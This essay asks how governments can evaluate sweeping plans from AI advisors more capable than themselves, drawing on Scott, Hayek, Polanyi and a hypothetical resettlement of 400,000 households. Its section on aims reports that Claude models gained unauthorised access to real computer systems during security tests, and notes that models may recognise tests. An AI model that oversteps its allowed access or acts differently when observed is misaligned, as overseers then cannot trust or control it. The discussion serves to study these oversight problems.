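# How overseers should evaluate sweeping plans proposed by more capable AI advisors

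## The problem of judging a plan one could not have written

An AI advisor is an AI system that proposes what to do and leaves the decision to people. Civil servants in Britain and Japan already use AI systems to gather evidence and draft documents, and these systems can also write a whole policy on request. The people who must decide whether to adopt that policy may be worse planners than the system that wrote it. Research on AI oversight has only recently asked how they can still judge it well, but governments have long faced the same problem, since ministers must make decisions based on advice from engineers, economists and doctors whose work they could not have done themselves.

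The *overseer* is the person or body, such as a minister or a parliament, that must approve, change or reject a plan and is accountable for the result. The *advisor* is the AI system that proposes the plan and has no authority to carry it out. The *capability gap* is the difference between what the advisor can work out and what the overseer can work out unaided, so it stays the same if the overseer hires an expert such as a hydrologist. A *sweeping plan* changes many people's lives at once, has parts that depend on one another, and is hard to undo. A new tax form affects millions of people but is not a sweeping plan, because a government can withdraw it the next year.

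A more capable AI advisor reasons better than its overseers, but it does not necessarily know more about a given place. It may understand crop models far better than any official and still not know that a certain well turns salty in August. The officials may not know this either, but the people who drink from the well do.

### A plan for 400,000 households

Suppose a farm ministry, in a country where most farmers live scattered, asks its advisor how to raise food output. The advisor proposes to move 400,000 households into 800 new villages within three years. Each village would get a road, a clinic, a school and piped water, and every household would grow maize from the same high-yield seed, with the fertiliser and planting calendar that suit it. The reasoning is easy to follow. Scattered families are expensive to reach with roads and farm advice, and the new seed far outyields the old ones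 at research stations.

At 500 households per village, the ministry would have to open about 22 villages a month and move about 365 families every day, even during harvest. The parts of the plan also depend on one another. The seed needs the fertiliser, the fertiliser can't be delivered without the road, and the road pays for itself only if the families come. Suppose the plan needs ten assumptions of this kind to hold, each 95 percent likely. If they are independent, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. An official who went through the plan line by line and found every line convincing could still be approving a plan with about a 40 percent chance of failing.

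| Part of the plan | What the ministry can check | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Village sites | Positions on the map, distance to roads, building costs | Whether the water lasts through a dry year; who already claims the land |
| Maize package | Yields at research stations, prices of seed and fertiliser | Yields on tired soil, after late rain, in a family short of hands |
| Households | The number on the register | What each family lives on besides its registered crop, and would lose by moving |
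| Timetable | Whether the dates and the budget add up | Whether 365 families a day will go, and what local officials will do if they refuse |
| Reasoning | Whether the cited studies exist and the sums are right | Which options the advisor threw out, and which it never thought of |

Most of the middle column is things the state had counted before anyone asked for a plan. The political scientist James Scott thought this was typical of how states see.

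### Forecasts, recommendations and proofs

People sensibly accept plenty of advice they could not have produced. A farmer who knows no meteorology can still judge a weather service by counting how often its forecasts are followed by rain. If the service gives a 70 percent chance of rain on a hundred different days, it should rain on about seventy of them. This works because the farmer learns the result the next day, the forecast doesn't affect the weather, and there are always more forecasts to check.

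A single recommendation has fewer effects to check than a sweeping plan. Suppose the advisor tells the ministry to plant a week earlier in one district. Officials can compare that district's harvest with its neighbour's. If it is disappointing, they can go back to the old date, having risked only one season in one district.

An overseer can check a mathematical proof without waiting for any outcome. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. One day later, the volunteers and researchers who maintain Lean declared it correct on four grounds in the Lean and Mathlib communities'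 *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. The code compiled on dozens of people's machines. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the Mathlib statement. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged one of these efforts, which replayed 175,187 modules of code without a rejection. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from the same company whose model had found the proof. The verdict doesn't depend on trusting the tool, because anyone with the computing power can repeat the run.

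Nobody can read 17 million lines in a day, and the Lean statement left the explanation of the proof's new ideas to later work. So mathematicians accepted a result before they understood it, without needing to trust its source. They could do so because only one short statement required human judgement. Experts had settled that statement beforehand, and everything after it followed fixed rules.

The ministry cannot check a social plan in a comparable way. The goal "raise food output" is less precise than a theorem. It could mean tonnes or meals, next year or over twenty years, and it doesn't specify what the ministry may do to families who would rather stay where they are. The plan's premises concern rivers, soils and people, and a program can't test them by verifying the budget. The ministry also can't use the methods that work for ordinary advice. The resettlement happens only once, so the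 ministry can't build a track record, and if everyone moves, no neighbouring district remains for comparison. Researchers dispute whether checking a plan is easier than making one, and a staged rollout would make the scheme somewhat more like an ordinary recommendation. But if the ministry followed the plan as written, it would learn whether the plan was good only after carrying it out.

### Three faults with one symptom

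Suppose the ministry approves the plan, and five years later the country grows less food than before. The advisor may have put forty villages beside a river without knowing that it fails one year in four, since no record available to it mentioned this. Or the ministry may have wanted people fed while the advisor worked towards tonnes of maize delivered to depots, a document that officials would like, or some end that nobody gave it. Or the plan may have been sound but people carried it out badly, delivering the seed three weeks after the rains and skimping on the pipes.

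A plan can produce a poor harvest because the planner lacked knowledge, had the wrong aim, or saw the plan badly executed. The harvest looks the same in each case, but the remedies differ. If knowledge was missing, the ministry should talk to farmers. That won't correct a wrong aim, and may make matters worse, since an advisor with the wrong aim can use better information to pursue it more effectively. If execution was bad, the ministry needs auditors and lorries. Whoever drew up the plan has a reason to blame execution, because that clears the plan itself.

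These kinds of fault also overlap. If a plan needs a more punctual civil service than the country has, its bad execution is partly a fault of knowledge, because the plan rests on a false belief about the civil service. A British reform planned entirely by humans shows how hard it can be to tell the faults apart. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes a £3.7 billion overhaul of probation that the Ministry of Justice launched in 2014. The ministry handed low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies, which it paid by results. It moved quickly, ran no pilot and overrode the objections of probation staff. It had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefit, but while the share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, the number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22 percent, and ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million.

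Even flawless administrators working without haste would have faced the same problem, because reoffending figures take two years to arrive and, by Gilbert's account, nobody can attribute them to a particular company. The contracts paid for something the ministry could not measure. Gilbert writes that anyone working in the field could have explained this. That is easier to say in hindsight, but staff did object at the time, and the parliamentary committee that audits public spending warned in 2016 that the payment model could not work. People in the probation service understood the problem, but those who approved the plan did not act on that knowledge.

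### Why good aims cannot be assumed

Overseers draw on a lot of background knowledge about human advisors, such as roughly what a civil servant wants and stands to lose. They know much less about an AI system, whose dispositions come from a training process that its developers only partly understand. A system that pursues something other than what its developers intended is usually called *misaligned*.

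Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as "low". Its earlier rating was "very low", according to ai.rud.is' blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an outside assessment, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

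This is uncomfortable for anyone hoping to rely on a very capable advisor. A ministry consults the advisor because it is more capable than the ministry's officials, but the main reason for comfort was that its capability was limited. That reason weakens as the gap widens, though not necessarily at the same rate, since skill at planning farms and skill at evading control need not grow together. Jurkovic and colleagues also acknowledge that the review was "relatively lightweight", that it drew only on Anthropic's own report, and that Anthropic could have vetoed it, although the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The review dealt with catastrophe, so it would not have captured the risk of a plan that leans slightly towards whatever officials find persuasive, even though such a plan could ruin a harvest.

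Testing the advisor beforehand has limits. Anthropic says one limitation of its assessment is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If they do, good behaviour during tests is weaker evidence of how they will behave afterwards.

A wrong aim need not involve a hidden purpose, either. During security tests in the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had deliberately switched off some safeguards for those tests, and breaking into computers is very different from setting farm policy. But "raise food output" is a narrow task too. An advisor could pursue exactly what the ministry asked for and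 give no weight to anything the ministry forgot to mention.

### What governments use AI for in 2026

The documented uses of AI in policymaking are modest compared with the resettlement plan. In Britain, the innovation charity Nesta has built Policy Atlas, a tool that finds and summarises evidence on policies from around the world. Kanders (2026), in *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?*, reports on pilots with 40 people at the health department and ten at the Cabinet Office. Users valued the tool for orienting them quickly and showing them what other countries had tried. One research officer said that it saved a great deal of time, but that understanding and weighing the evidence took as long as before. Kanders concludes that such a tool lets people begin judging sooner but does not replace an analyst or a full appraisal.

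This is one user's remark from a small pilot, but it raises a concern for oversight. If AI makes proposals faster to write but no faster to evaluate, overseers will have more of them to evaluate in the same amount of time. Nesta also sees a use for AI in oversight itself, where it could help central teams question the claims, assumptions and omissions in what departments send them.

Japan's Digital Agency began a larger trial, of a government AI system called Gennai, in May 2026. The trial is open in stages to about 180,000 staff across all ministries and is due to run until March 2027, according to AiSeek's news summary *Government AI ‘Gennai’ launches large-scale pilot for about 180,000 officials* (2026). At the end of October the agency added a trial application that searches past answers and drafts replies to questions in parliament. The agency stressed that officials would finalise every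 answer and make the policy decisions, as News On Japan's *Japan Introduces AI to Reduce Civil Servants' Workloads* reports.

In both countries, people keep the final decision. This is a meaningful check on a draft reply to parliament, because the official who signs it could have written it with more time and so can judge it. Under the same rule, the ministry would have the authority to decide on the resettlement plan but no obvious way to tell whether the plan is any good.

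### The case for AI advisors

Those who want AI advisors can point to how governments plan without them. Gilbert, who has worked in government, describes watching policy take shape overnight among "four blokes from the same school" in a room in Downing Street, ready for announcement in the morning. An overseer who rejects an advisor's plan is still left with imperfect alternatives. The farm ministry would fall back on last year's policy or a hunch, and if the advisor was right, people would go hungry unnecessarily.

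Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, makes a more ambitious case. It requires that people turn to AI systems as trusted advisors, that the systems deserve this trust because they use reliable methods for finding out what is true, and that they share enough of those methods for different advisors, and the people they advise, to trust one another's reasoning. Under those conditions, Goldhaber argues, advisors would warn against a runaway acceleration in AI development if and only if it really was dangerous, and humanity could coordinate around the warning. Each government would know that its rivals were hearing much the same advice, so they could cooperate instead of competing. On this argument, developers must not build an advisor to favour a given policy, since fixing the conclusion in advance would destroy the trust that the scheme depends on.

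Goldhaber acknowledges that advisors might flatter their users' existing beliefs or absorb the biases of the companies that make them, and that decision-makers might gradually stop deciding anything. The most serious concern for the farm ministry is validation. Goldhaber assumes that advisors will produce good answers, but grants that "it might be too hard to validate" that their advice is wise. Goldhaber hopes that evaluations, audits and shared institutions can earn the trust. They may, but they would have to exist before the ministry could rely on them, and an advisor that passed every audit of its honesty could still be wrong about the river.

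The research group Forethought has a more modest proposal. Its *AI tools for strategic awareness* describes tools that would provide forecasts on request, as good as those of the best human forecasters, and scenario planning that anyone could use to explore where a course of action might lead. A ministry could put the resettlement plan through such a tool in an afternoon and ask what happens if the rains fail in the second year. One reader with experience of scenario planning objected, in a comment on the article, that much of the value comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future. If the exercise is automated, people who know the context, partly in ways they could not fully put into words, are no longer there to suggest more options. The reader did not consider this objection fatal, but in the farm ministry's case the people with that knowledge are the families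 it would be moving.

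## Legibility and what planners leave out

The farm ministry's register lists one crop beside each name. Officials compiled it for their own purposes, such as tax, and the advisor based its plan on it. James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) is the best-known account of how this kind of planning can go wrong. Scott calls a society *legible* to the degree that a distant authority has sorted it into categories that the authority can record and act on. He argues that legibility let states attempt huge improvement schemes, and that many of these schemes failed because of what the categories left out.

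His argument starts with tax. Early modern states knew very little about who their subjects were, where they lived or what they owned. In seventeenth-century France, no community paid more than a third of the main land tax the crown assessed on it. The crown made up the shortfall by forcing loans, selling offices and, worst of all, quartering soldiers on towns, which often ruined the towns. To tax people in proportion to what they had, the state needed lists of people and of land measured in the same units everywhere.

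Officials record only what serves their purpose. They want facts in writing, fixed at one date and on a standard scale, so that they can add them up. They have to classify a woman who farms in spring, sells cloth in summer and nurses her mother all winter as either "gainfully employed" or not. Scott doesn't object to this in itself. He compares such records to maps, which also have to leave out details, such as potholes, to be useful.

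Scott objects to what an authority can do with the map. If several families share overlapping claims to a field and the surveyor writes down one owner, the courts will recognise that owner from then on and the other families lose their claims, so the state has changed the village to match its record. Yet any working village, farm or factory depends on habits that nobody wrote down. Scott's neatest illustration is the work-to-rule strike, in which workers bring a factory almost to a halt by following its rules exactly, because the rules never described how the work got done. He calls the practical skill that fills this gap *metis*, and an authority that suppresses it damages its own scheme.

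### The German forests

Scott's model case is the forestry that officials in Prussia and Saxony developed between about 1765 and 1800. Wood was running short, and the treasuries wanted to know how much timber they could sell each year without using up the forest. This forestry was part of a wider enthusiasm for measurement, which Frängsmyr, Heilbron and Rider's *The Quantifying Spirit in the 18th Century* (1990) traces in fields from astronomy to the census.

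Johann Gottlieb Beckmann, an early forester, sent assistants walking abreast through a surveyed plot to mark every tree with a nail in one of five colours, depending on the tree's size. Each assistant started with a known number of nails, so Beckmann could count the trees of each size by subtracting the nails left over. Mathematicians then worked out the volume of wood in a standard tree, or *Normalbaum*, of each size. A forester could use their tables to estimate the timber and revenue of a whole forest from his office. The tables left out fodder, thatch, fruit, medicinal bark, birds and fungi.

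The tables worked best where the trees were alike, so foresters made them more alike. They cleared the underbrush, cut the number of species, often to one, and planted the trees at the same time in straight rows. Norway spruce became the favourite because it was hardy, grew fast and sold well. The first crop reversed the decline in the wood supply, raised the return on the land and shortened the wait between planting and felling. That wait could still be eighty years, so a forester who planted a stand retired long before anyone knew how the next one would do.

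Scott cites the forester Richard Plochmann, who wrote in 1968 that output typically fell by 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce. Spruce has shallow roots, but the first generation could follow the deep channels that the old hardwoods had left in the soil and feed on the mild humus from their leaves. By the second generation the soil had compacted and the channels were gone. Spruce needles rot slowly and form a raw humus, whose acids washed nutrients out of the ground. Trees of one age and species also fell together in storms and fed the pests that specialised in them. Foresters responded by putting up nesting boxes for the birds that had lost their hollow trees, and by raising ant colonies for local schoolchildren to tend.

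The foresters had left out some things they needed themselves and others that the peasants needed. They needed the soil, so ignoring it eventually hurt their own timber figures. The peasants lost their grazing, firewood and medicines at once, but no timber table would ever have shown that loss. Similarly, if the farm ministry measures its resettlement by tonnes of registered maize, it may in time discover a mistake about the soil, but it will never discover that families have lost their goats.

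### How well the story holds up

The forestry story has become a parable, but the evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests. FAO's *Evidence of productivity changes*, a review by the United Nations food and agriculture agency, reports that the first serious signs of falling spruce yields appeared in Germany in the 1920s, but that later investigations did not confirm an extensive problem. Growth rates in Europe are now generally higher than they were fifty years earlier. Pretzsch (2018) also describes Central European forests as growing at unprecedentedly high rates despite droughts, and cites earlier work that found accelerated growth in Norway spruce.

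This doesn't quite refute Plochmann. The FAO review credits the faster growth to more carbon dioxide in the air, more nitrogen in the rain, better planting stock and the end of harmful practices, which could hide some damage to the soil. But one of those harmful practices was raking up leaf litter, which Spiecker (2024) lists among the ways people had exploited these forests for centuries. Spiecker places spruce planting in a later phase of restoration, partly on abandoned farmland. So the foresters were often not replacing an ancient, healthy wood, and some of the customary uses they stopped had harmed the trees.

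Plantations elsewhere suggest that planting one species is not the whole explanation. In South Australia, second crops of radiata pine grew about 30 percent less than the first, and the reports alarmed foresters in the early 1960s. By 1990 researchers had traced most of the fall to weeds and to site preparation that wasted organic matter, especially burning. Once foresters changed these practices and planted better stock, second and third crops outgrew the first. In Swaziland, the managers of a 62,000-hectare forest of a single pine species left felling debris on the ground. On most of the land the third crop held about 11 percent more wood than the second at the same age, without fertiliser. The pine there may have improved genetically, which could mask a small decline, but the FAO review finds no serious threat so far.

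Recent German figures give more support to Scott's other claim, that uniform forests are fragile. According to Riedel (2024), in *Results of the 2022 National Forest Inventory*, spruce covered 460,000 hectares less in 2022 than in 2012, and the volume of standing spruce fell by 18.2 percent between 2017 and 2022 as drought and bark beetles killed the trees. Oeko-Institut's *Earlier estimation of developments in the CO2 storage capacity of forests* puts spruce mortality in those years at 9 to 12 percent and reports a much smaller rise in mortality for other species. Uniformity doesn't explain all of the loss, since spruce is poorly suited to a hotter climate, and beech and oak have suffered too. But if Germany had planted less spruce, it would have lost less of its forest to drought and bark beetles.

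None of this shows whether the scheme was a mistake. The economist Paul Seabright, who reviewed the book in the London Review of Books in 1999, calls Scott "infuriatingly (and characteristically) coy" about whether Germany would have been better off without scientific forestry. The complaint is fair, because Scott says that the first crop did very well but not how much more it yielded than the old forest. If it yielded over 43 percent more, a second crop that yielded 30 percent less than the first would still have yielded more than the old forest, since 0.7 times 1.43 is about 1. The foresters may have been right if only wood counts, and the case against them would then rest mainly on what the peasants lost.

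### Four conditions for disaster

Foresters who misjudge the soil lose timber, but Scott wants to explain far worse outcomes, such as the famines that followed the collectivisation of farming. He argues that a full disaster needs four things together. The first is the administrative simplification already described, which makes sweeping schemes possible. The second is *high modernism*, his name for a strong confidence that experts can redesign society from above on scientific lines, which makes people want such schemes. The third is an authoritarian state willing to impose them by force, and the fourth is a civil society too weak to resist.

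Scott sees high modernism as a faith that, unlike science, is uncritical. Its followers tend to judge a village or a farm by whether it looks orderly. They are also so sure of the future that they barely discount its benefits for risk. Suppose the resettlement promises gains worth 100 and imposes costs worth 70 whether or not it succeeds. An official who takes success for granted expects a net gain of 30. If the chance of success is 60 percent, as in the ten-assumption example, and failure brings no gain, the expected gain is 60 and the plan loses 10 on average.

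An AI advisor could affect all four conditions, but it bears most directly on simplification, because it plans from records and can process far more of them than any office of clerks. It might keep more of the detail that earlier planners had to discard, or it might just ask the state to register more of people's lives.

An AI advisor could also encourage high-modernist faith in its overseers even if it doesn't share that faith. Scott points out that a sixty-year-old in nineteenth-century Manchester, who had watched steam power and railways arrive, had good reason to expect further marvels. An official who had just seen an AI system prove the Riemann hypothesis would be in a similar position, and might trust its farm plan because of the proof, which has nothing to do with farming. It would help if the advisor stated plainly how likely each of its assumptions was to fail.

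The advisor has no authority, so it can't make a state authoritarian, but it can write a plan that only an authoritarian state could carry out. A timetable that requires moving 365 families a day leaves officials little time to persuade anyone. Officials can also use the same register to locate households for a clinic and to find those that have refused to move. A ministry could use its advisor to answer farmers' objections faster than the farmers could raise them, but the farmers could use an advisor of their own to raise better objections. It is unclear which effect on civil society would be larger.

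Scott thinks working representative institutions have been the most important barrier to such schemes, because governments that can lose elections have to adapt their plans to local opinion. The British probation reform fits this view. It was costly, but nobody starved, and the government cut it short after Parliament's auditors had criticised it in public. An overseer in a democracy therefore has less to fear from a bad plan than Scott's worst cases suggest, as long as the people it affects can still obstruct it.

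The political scientist David Laitin objected in 1999 that Scott's evidence was selective, since an author free to choose from all of history can always find confirming cases. A collection of disasters can show whether all four conditions were present each time, but working out how often the four together end in disaster would also require counting the schemes that had all of them and turned out tolerably. An overseer can therefore use the conditions as warning signs, but not to estimate the probability that a plan will fail.

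In *Book Review*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2017) lists what James Scott concedes in his book, including that cholera killed people in the old unplanned cities and that scientific farming multiplied harvests. Alexander finds it hard to see what remains of the book's argument. James Scott's answer is that he never opposed legibility or planning as such. He credits state simplifications with public health, social security and equality before the law, and criticizes planners who shut out local knowledge and have the power to override objections. Alexander suspects that much of the harm comes from changing everything at once, whereas Western farmers could add one improvement at a time and see how it worked. But he also gives a counterexample, the Meiji Restoration, in which Japan's new rulers quickly remade the country after 1868 and succeeded.

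Japan is a strong counterexample to the claim that rapid change from above must fail, but a weaker one to the claim about local knowledge, because Scott mentions that Meiji technical teams began by studying what farmers had invented and took those ideas to the laboratory to improve. Alexander notes that most of the book's good examples concern farming or the resettlement of peasants, and doubts how far they extend to other matters. The farm ministry's plan involves both farming and resettlement, so that doubt gives the ministry no reason to dismiss the examples.

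### A legible society and a legible plan

Scott uses "legibility" to describe how readable a society is to whoever governs or plans for it. A plan can also be legible to the overseer who has to approve it. People easily confuse the two because both feel like clarity. An official who can follow every step of a resettlement plan may feel that he understands the countryside when he understands only a document about it.

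A plan can be easy to read because it leaves out things that matter. Suppose the ministry's register lists a household as growing maize and harvesting 1,000 kilograms a year, and the advisor forecasts 1,800 kilograms in the new village, a gain of 80 percent. Suppose the family also keeps goats on common land, grows beans between the maize rows and gathers fruit in the hungry months, and that all this is worth another 900 kilograms of maize but isn't in the register. If the move ends these activities, the family goes from the equivalent of 1,900 kilograms to 1,800 and is about 5 percent worse off. Including them would make the plan more complete but harder to read, because they vary from one valley to the next and the minister would no longer have a single number to compare.

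Now suppose the advisor did put the local details back. It might produce a separate scheme for each of the 800 villages, with its own crops, grazing rights and dates, at forty pages apiece. Nobody at the ministry would read 32,000 pages. This plan might be much better for the farmers, but the overseer would be less able to judge it. An advisor could also write forty pages about a village from the same thin register. So the overseer can't treat clarity as a sign that a plan is good, or complexity as a sign that it respects local conditions.

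An overseer who rewards clarity may also get plans that are too simple. If ministries approve the plans they can follow, developers have a reason to train advisors to write such plans, and the easiest way to simplify a plan is to leave out whatever is hard to record. Something similar happened in German forestry, where a tidy forest became the accepted mark of good management and inspectors came to judge a forest guard by how neat his section looked. When the Ethiopian state forced farmers into gridded villages, one man had to move a well-built house about twenty feet to line it up with its neighbours, though the move did nothing to improve the house.

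For each figure the plan relies on, the ministry can ask what the people who compiled it had no reason to write down, and who would lose if that thing disappeared. These questions are narrower than whether the plan makes sense, and asking them gives the ministry some protection. The advisor may be able to list good candidates, such as grazing, gathering, shared labour and seasonal work. The register doesn't show which of these matter in a particular valley, but the list would give officials something to go and ask about.

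### Simple plans that were right

A simple plan can be a good one. Seabright opens his review with a wealthy couple who bought land in the Languedoc in the early 1970s, knew nothing about making wine, and followed the advice of two professors who believed that science could match any tradition. One guide compared the first vintage they declared, in 1978, to Château Lafite. Seabright says that people who hear the start of this story never expect it to end well. He thinks we enjoy stories in which book learning fails, and that Scott has written a collection of them.

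The vineyard is a good corrective, but it differs from a resettlement in ways that favour the professors. They had assessed the climate and geology of that particular land, so they were applying textbook knowledge to local facts. The couple also chose the scheme and bore the risk themselves. Seabright's other example, childbirth, is a closer match for a national plan. In many poor countries, he writes, traditional practice allowed people to cut the umbilical cord with a dirty, rusting sickle. Modern hygiene displaced such customs, and he credits hygiene and public health with almost all of the dramatic fall in infant mortality. The advice to use a clean blade leaves out nearly everything about a particular village, but it is right everywhere because infection works in much the same way in every village.

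This suggests that a simple plan can succeed if the things it leaves out make little difference to the result, or if the planner can hold them steady. The clean blade meets the first condition. The Swaziland pines may owe their success partly to the second, since one company managed the whole forest and left the organic matter in place. The ministry's maize package would meet either condition only if soil, rain and family labour had little effect on the yield or were under somebody's control, and a farmer would reject both claims.

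Seabright also accuses Scott of favouring the picturesque, and of sharing the anxiety that "progress is somehow inimical to charm". Scott denies that he admires tradition uncritically and says that local knowledge often goes along with domination and exclusion. Seabright replies, in effect, that Scott makes such concessions and then carries on as if he hadn't. Seabright has a point about the tone, especially where a chapter on scientific agriculture follows those on Soviet and Tanzanian coercion as though they were all failures of the same kind. The charge weakens the argument about records less, because peasants got food from the old forest whether or not it was charming.

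### Companies that simplify

Some readers took the book as a case for free markets. *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (DeLong, 1999) places it at the end of Austrian economists' long struggle against central planning. Scott rejects that use of the book because he thinks large companies simplify too, though for them it has to be profitable. He describes poultry firms that supply farmers with chicks and feed and dictate the buildings and feeding times. Because this makes the farms alike, one inspector can check a hundred of them, and the firm doesn't need to understand each one.

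The political scientist Henry Farrell applies the idea to technology platforms in *High Modernism made our world*, an essay from the week after Scott's death in 2024. He compares the planners of the 1960s to the Silicon Valley entrepreneurs who believed that algorithms with a well-chosen objective would make the world more efficient and harmonious. His main example is Facebook's ambition to connect everyone. A platform reduces loose and varied relationships to a simpler form it can measure, and people then conduct their relationships in that form. Farrell also quotes the technologists Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier, who say that computing uses the same tricks Scott documented, but faster and in more places.

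The parallel is limited because Facebook could not send soldiers to make anyone join, so the third of Scott's conditions is missing. Farrell also finds Scott much better at criticism than at proposing alternatives, since hardly anybody, peasants included, wants to go back to a society run on peasant knowledge. But he also points to large language models, which Scott's categories don't cover. The planners of the last century worked with explicit rules and classifications. A large language model simplifies the text it learned from, but what it learns is nothing like a rule, and it isn't practical skill either. Farrell leaves open whether such models will ease or worsen the problems Scott described.

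Earlier planners gave everyone the same seed partly because no office could have managed 400,000 different farms. An AI advisor is much less limited in this way, so if it proposes one maize package for the whole country, officials at the farm ministry should ask why. Buying a single seed and fertiliser in bulk may be cheaper, in which case the advisor can show them the saving. The advisor may also have proposed one package because the register lists one crop per household, or because ministries tend to approve uniform plans.

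## Local and tacit knowledge

The farm ministry could fill only some of the gaps in its register by making it longer. Officials could list every crop, goat and well, and an AI advisor could easily read 400,000 long entries. The ministry would learn which wells turn salty. It would learn much less about a farmer's sense of when to plant, and nothing about how families who have never met will get along in a new village.

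*Local knowledge* is knowledge of particular places, people and moments, held by those who live or work there. *Tacit knowledge* is skill or judgement that people can use but cannot fully put into words. Knowing that the well is salty is local knowledge but not tacit, since anyone who drinks from it can say so. Tacit knowledge need not be local, since the skill of riding a bicycle works in any town.

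### Hayek on scattered facts

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic case for local knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that nobody ever has all the facts about what people want and what resources exist, because those facts exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate people. Many economists of the time had taken these facts as given and treated planning as a logic problem of finding the best use of the resources. Hayek accepted that a panel of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But somebody also has to know that a machine is standing idle, or that a cargo ship is about to sail half empty, and experts have no advantage in knowing such things.

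Hayek thought such local facts could not reach a central planner as statistics. To compile statistics, officials have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, so a pond that dries up in March and one that never does are both counted simply as ponds. The facts also change daily, and a plan based on last month's may be useless. He concluded that the "man on the spot" should make the decisions that depend on such facts.

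That person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek argued that prices provide this information. If a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, its price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin or switch to a substitute. Hardly any of them know, or need to know, why the price rose.

Prices would help the ministry with fertiliser but not with everything in its plan. The price of maize doesn't show that a field will be exhausted in ten years, and neighbours who share a well don't usually charge each other for the water. Hayek's point about statistics has also weakened, since a computer can now keep a separate record for each pond. But he also argued that a planner can benefit from knowledge without obtaining it, by leaving a decision to the person who has it. This argument doesn't depend on markets or technology. If farmers choose their own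 planting dates, the ministry doesn't have to know how they choose. The resettlement plan takes that decision away from them by fixing the planting calendar.

### Polanyi and Scott on skill

Hayek's shipper could tell a planner about the half-empty ship if there were time. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell," meaning that people have some knowledge they couldn't pass on even with unlimited time.

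*Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) distinguishes what people attend to from what they rely on. A blindfolded person using a stick to find their way for the first time feels it jerk against their hand. With practice, they stop noticing the jerks and feel the far end of the stick hitting obstacles. They still rely on the sensations in their hand, but they attend to the obstacles. Polanyi thinks that people often can't describe what they rely on, and that they perform worse if they try to attend to it, as when a batsman looks at the bat and misses the ball.

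Polanyi agrees that researchers can film a cyclist and work out which movements keep the bicycle upright, and that their findings may help in training. But the cyclist could ride before anyone made the film, and a learner who has mastered each movement must still find the knack of combining them. Polanyi also cites experiments in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of the syllables with an electric shock. People began to anticipate the shocks, but when asked which syllables came before a shock, they named the wrong ones. If farming skill is at all like this, a good farmer could give an official the wrong explanation of how she picks her planting day, even if she is sincere and confident.

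Scott's *metis* overlaps with both Hayek's local knowledge and Polanyi's tacit knowledge. His example of the harbour pilot shows where the three writers differ. A captain who can cross an ocean hands the ship over to a local pilot to enter a port. Hayek would be most interested in the pilot's knowledge of where the sandbar lies this week, which the pilot could radio to the captain. Polanyi would be more interested in how the pilot senses that the ship is starting to drift. Scott stresses that the pilot's skill comes from long practice in one harbour and that much of it would be useless in another.

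They also disagree about what threatens this knowledge. Hayek worries about central planning and favors markets. Scott thinks large companies also have reason to replace workers' skill with rules, because managers struggle to control workers whose skills they don't understand. Polanyi, who isn't writing about planning, thinks scientists rely on tacit knowledge as much as peasants do, so it would be a mistake to assume that the ministry's experts have only explicit knowledge or that the farmers have only skill.

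### Lange's reply, and Hayek's answer

The Polish economist Oskar Lange thought that planning was largely a problem of computation. The Italian economists Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had shown that simultaneous equations could describe the prices at which supply meets demand in a socialist economy. Hayek and the British economist Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve thousands of such equations in practice. In the 1930s Lange answered that a planning board did not need to solve them because it could set prices by trial and error, raising a price whenever demand exceeded supply and lowering it whenever supply exceeded demand.

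Suppose that at a price of p, farmers want 120 − 10p sacks of seed and dealers supply 20 + 10p. Anyone with these formulas can work out that supply equals demand at a price of 5, when both are 70 sacks. A board without the formulas might start with a price of 3. Farmers then want 90 sacks but dealers supply only 50, so the board raises the price and keeps adjusting it until the shortage disappears.

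In a 1967 essay, Lange wrote that his answer had become much simpler. Planners could put the equations into a computer and have the solution "in less than a second". He described the market as a pre-electronic computing device, and a poor one, because its adjustments are slow and may never settle.

The board found the right price by watching what farmers and dealers did, but someone has to give the computer the formulas before it can start. Lange made the calculation faster by leaving out the step in which people revealed what they wanted. Hayek had already objected to this in 1945, writing that to treat all the facts as known to one mind is "to assume the problem away". *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, a later paper on planning by computer, also sets aside the question of how planners arrive at the plan's requirements.

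Hayek had also criticised the trial-and-error version in *Socialist Calculation*, a 1940 review. Lange had written that the administrators of a socialist economy would know as much about production as capitalist entrepreneurs do. Hayek agreed, if "administrators" meant every factory manager and official taken together, but said it didn't follow that the board could use all this knowledge to draw up a plan. In the same way, the country's farmers may together know everything the ministry needs without the ministry knowing it.

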